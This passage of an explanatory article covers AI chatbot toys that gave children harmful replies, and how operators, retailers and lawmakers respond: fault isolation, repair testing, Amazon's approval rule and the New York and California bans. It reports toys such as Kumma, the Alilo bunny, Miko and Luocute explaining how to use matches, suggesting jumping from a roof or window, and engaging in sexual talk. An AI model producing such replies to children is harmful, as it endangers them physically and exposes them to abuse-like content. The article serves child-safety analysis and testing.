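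The operator should protect users without waiting for a diagnosis. If a proper repair takes two weeks, the toy will give the instructions another 560 times. A temporary rule that makes it change the subject whenever matches come up would give about 200 children a day a dull answer, but that is a minor drawback. The operator could also return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with its over-agreeable update, or limit the length of sessions. For the worst faults, it can switch off conversation and leave the toy playing recorded songs.

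### Finding the part that failed

A harmful reply that reaches a child has got past the model's training, the operator's instructions and any filter, so in a sense they all failed. To find out which one to repair, the engineer changes one thing at a time and runs the input again. These results are invented:

| What the engineer changes | Replies with match instructions, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
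| Uses the previous model version | 18 |
| Uses the previous instructions, no. 36 | 3 |
| Sends only the child's last message | 1 |

The difference between 20 and 18 could easily be chance, so the model update probably didn't cause the fault. The new instructions probably did, and they cause it when a long conversation comes before the question. The filter also needs attention. The monitor flagged this reply but didn't stop the toy from saying it. Running the same check before the toy speaks would have blocked the reply.

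A simple word filter can't fix some faults. Office of Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a test in which someone told the Miko robot that they liked jumping from their bunk, and asked where else they could jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. These words are harmless in most conversations, and blocking "roof" would also stop the robot from talking about Father Christmas landing on one. Miko's maker should instead change the robot's instructions, or add an automated judge that is given the question and the child's age.

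### Testing the repair

An engineer may fix only the exact problem a parent reported. A toy that has learned to avoid the word "matches", for example, may still explain how to use a lighter. The operator can test for this by writing 50 differently worded requests about fire and showing the engineer only 25. If the repaired toy does much better on those 25 than on the other 25, the repair is too narrow.

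The operator also needs enough test runs. Children ask this toy about matches 1,400 times a week, or 200 times a day. If the toy gives no match instructions in 100 runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the remaining failure rate is below 3%, which could still mean that six children a day get the instructions. To be 95% confident that the toy gives them less than once a week on average, the operator needs about 3 × 1,400 = 4,200 runs without a failure, on inputs that resemble what children ask. Software can do these runs overnight and a second model can judge the replies, though it will miss some bad ones.

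The operator should also replay a few thousand harmless conversations, because a toy that now refuses to discuss birthday candles has a new fault.

Replaying an old transcript can test the new version's next reply at any point in a conversation, but not how the conversation would continue, because the child's later messages respond to what the old version said. To test how it would continue, the operator needs people or software to play the child, in sessions at least as long as the one that failed. Testing a repair only in two-minute chats could have missed the Kumma bear's worst fault, which Combs (2025) notes appeared in conversations of more than ten minutes.

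### Telling owners and watching for a return

The operator can easily use the log to find the families whose toy gave the instructions. At 40 a day, a 30-day log holds about 1,200 such conversations. The operator should tell those families what the toy said and when, so that they can talk to their child and move the matches. Other owners can get a general notice. The child safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 asked them to warn families who had already bought AI toys and to offer refunds, according to Daily Voice. But a shop knows who paid for a toy, which at Christmas is often a grandparent, so the operator, which usually has the family's account, is better placed to reach the family.

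The operator then has to repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the filter changes. If the model provider releases an update every month, and each has a 10% chance of reviving the fault, the chance that the fault returns within a year is 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). Some providers let customers avoid updates by staying on one version until the provider retires it. Providers don't announce some updates, so it is sensible to run the tests weekly even when nothing seems to have changed. Somebody must have the authority to hold back an update that fails the tests.

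### Kumma and the Alilo bunny a year later

PIRG found sexually explicit conversation in two toys in late 2025 and tested both again in 2026.

| | Kumma (FoloToy) | Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) |
|---|---|---|
| First public finding | November 2025 | December 2025 |
| OpenAI's response | suspended the maker a day later | looked into whether the toy used its service |
| Maker's response | paused sales for about a week for an internal safety audit, then changed the toy | announced a "rigorous and detailed" review |
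| PIRG's result in 2026 | cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats | gave sexually explicit answers again |

The bunny's result is easier to interpret because one explicit answer proves that a toy still has a fault. The bunny gave advice on safe words and padded cuffs, and PIRG concluded that "Whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". But two tests a year apart can't show whether the repair never worked or worked until the next model update. Alilo could settle this by publishing what it changed and when, along with its own test results.

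Kumma's result is encouraging but weaker. If a toy still failed in one out of five long conversations, a tester who held five would see no failure about a third of the time. But Kumma was so willing to discuss sex in 2025 that luck probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Daily Voice's account doesn't cover how the bear now answers questions about knives and matches, which were half of the original problem. It also doesn't identify whether the improvement came from FoloToy's audit, a newer model or a better filter.

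FoloToy repaired its toy after it lost its model provider and its sales, while Alilo promised a review and carried on selling. Those losses may well be why FoloToy made the repair, but two toys can't establish that, because the companies may also differ in skill, money and choice of model. The two cases do show that a maker can greatly improve a bad toy, and that announcing a review is no evidence that it has done so.

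### Who can force a change

A model provider can act fastest. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its report, and didn't disclose the terms of the suspension, according to Ars Technica. A provider can also cut off service to toys already in homes, which a shop can't do. But Kumma could also run on a model from Mistral, which OpenAI can't switch off. A suspended company might also open another account, since signing up is easy.

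Shops can move nearly as quickly once they decide to. By 20 November 2026, days after PIRG's report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys it flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). Walmart, Target and Macy's also withdrew the Contixo cat, and Amazon eventually did too. Another maker, Smile, voluntarily withdrew some of its toys because they gave inconsistent replies and switched languages when they weren't meant to.

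Delisting a toy stops new sales at that shop but doesn't repair those already sold, and other shops can still sell it. As of 2 December, eBay had not followed Amazon in removing AI-powered toys (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*).

Politicians' letters are slower and carry less force. The senators who questioned FoloToy on 16 December 2025 had to write again eight weeks later for clarification (U.S. Senate, 2026). Regulators can impose recalls and penalties, but first they need a law that covers what a toy says.

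#### Amazon's approval rule

On 23 November 2026 Amazon told The Guardian only that products from outside sellers had to comply with the law. By 3 December it had removed most AI toys from its site and required brands to get approval before selling them. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) explains that Amazon screens few other products this way, including life jackets, fire extinguishers and car tyres. An approved toy must comply with privacy and design laws, filter its content, offer parental controls, and let parents review and delete their child's data.

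These are mostly features that a toy must have, but a toy can have a filter, as the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny did, without the filter working. For some kinds of product, Amazon accepts extra liability insurance or requires outside or continuing tests, but it is unclear which of these will apply to AI toys. The rule would be much stronger if approval depended on a published failure rate in long sessions and lapsed whenever the maker changed the model.

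*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists eight brands affected by the removals, including Curio, whose plush rocket had kept to its limits in PIRG's 2025 tests. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told Giella that a few AI toys had "slipped through the cracks", and called on Amazon to make its approval process transparent.

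### Is harmful speech a product defect?

Product safety agencies developed to address physical hazards such as choking, burns and poisoning. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall when a defect creates a substantial risk of injury, which the law defines as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. That definition could arguably cover a toy that tells a child how to strike a match or suggests jumping off the roof. It is a poor fit for a toy that discusses bondage with a five-year-old, although most parents would consider that toy just as defective. The Commission doesn't appear to have recalled any toy because of what the toy said.

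The European Union has adopted a toy safety regulation that extends to children's mental health, but most of it applies only from 2030.

Britain may provide an earlier test. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported on 6 November that the government was investigating a plush bunny sold as Luocute, a different toy from the Alilo bunny. When an adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children spoke to it as a young child would, it gave sexual replies, including a suggestion that the child could consent to being touched. Campaigners had found at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Amazon began removing the bunny after a journalist's enquiries, before the investigation ended.

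Even with a suitable law, an inspector would have trouble proving such a defect, because the operator can change an AI toy's replies before the inspector switches it on. At the start of an inquiry, a regulator should therefore order the operator to preserve its logs and software versions.

### The New York and California bans

Two states have avoided the question of defects by banning the whole category for a few years.

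| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Ends | 1 January 2031 | February 2032 |
| Toys covered | for children under 16 | for children 12 and under |
| Banned acts | making, selling, exchanging, or offering to retailers | making, selling, exchanging, distributing, or holding for sale |
| Enforcement | civil liability, as for companion chatbots | attorney general; up to $15,000 a day per violation |

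The text of California's ban, in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), has no start date, but new Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January. The ban's author describes it as lasting four years. New York's ban starts on the 90th day after it became law. Hughes (2026) points out in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that this is too late for this year's holiday shopping.

Both bans cover toys that contain an AI companion. California's definition requires a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York uses the definition from its 2025 companion chatbot law, which also concerns lasting relationships. A maker might argue that a toy that forgets every conversation falls outside both bans, and this argument might hold for the Miko 3, which does forget them.

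A maker might also label a small child's toy for ages 16 to 18, as many Amazon listings did. That shouldn't avoid California's rules, which apply if a company designed, marketed or manufactured the toy for younger children.

The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids any business to make or sell toys with AI companions, and it lets the attorney general win a case without proving that anyone suffered harm. But its enforcement clause mentions only an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. Hughes reports that the law applies to shops and online retailers, though a retailer may ask a court whether selling a toy counts as providing the companion inside it.

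Neither law takes toys away from families that already own them. Those toys will keep talking, but a company that can't sell new ones has less money for monitors and reviewers. Parents in both states should check whether the operator still supports their toy.

### A ban, or tests and certificates

Supporters of the bans want safety rules to come before the products. Steve Padilla, the California senator who wrote the state's ban, argues that parents rely on safety laws for ordinary toys and that the technology inside toys should meet the same standards. Ted Lempert of Children Now, which sponsored the bill, said it gives the state time to get those standards right, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Padilla's office. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies are building toys with the same technology as the companion app Sewell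 Setzer used before his death. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1. Its opponents included the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California, according to the California Legislature.

That case is stronger because these toys are hard to oversee. If an operator can't tell how often its toy harms children, selling the toy amounts to an experiment on the buyers.

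However, a ban treats a repaired toy like a faulty one. FoloToy fixed Kumma because it wanted to keep selling it, but under a ban the improved bear is as illegal as the old one. Children may also turn to chatbots on a parent's phone, which aren't meant for children. A 15-year-old in California will still be able to talk to a companion app, within the limits the state sets, but a shop there won't be able to sell that teenager a robot that does the same thing.

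A pause is also more useful if someone studies the risks while it lasts. Senator Gounardes' office said that several New York agencies would do so during the five years, but the Assembly's text does not provide for a study. Without one, lawmakers could face the same choice in 2032 with little new evidence.

Certification would let good toys stay on sale, but a certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. Makers would have an incentive to pick a lenient laboratory, and no short test can detect a child's slowly growing attachment. To be of much use, a certificate would have to expire with each significant software change. It would also have to cover both the toy and its operator, including what the operator's monitor misses, who reads the flags and how quickly that person can switch the toy off. This might be so expensive that it would effectively ban small makers.

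The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay wanted toys off sale until independent tests showed them to be safe, which amounts to a ban that certification would end. The sides mainly disagree about who should bear the risk while no adequate test exists. It seems fairer for companies to bear it, by waiting, when children are too young to recognise or report a harmful reply. The argument is weaker for a 12-year-old who can complain and whose parents get full transcripts, so New York and California might have done better to set a lower age limit and use the pause to develop a test for older children's toys.
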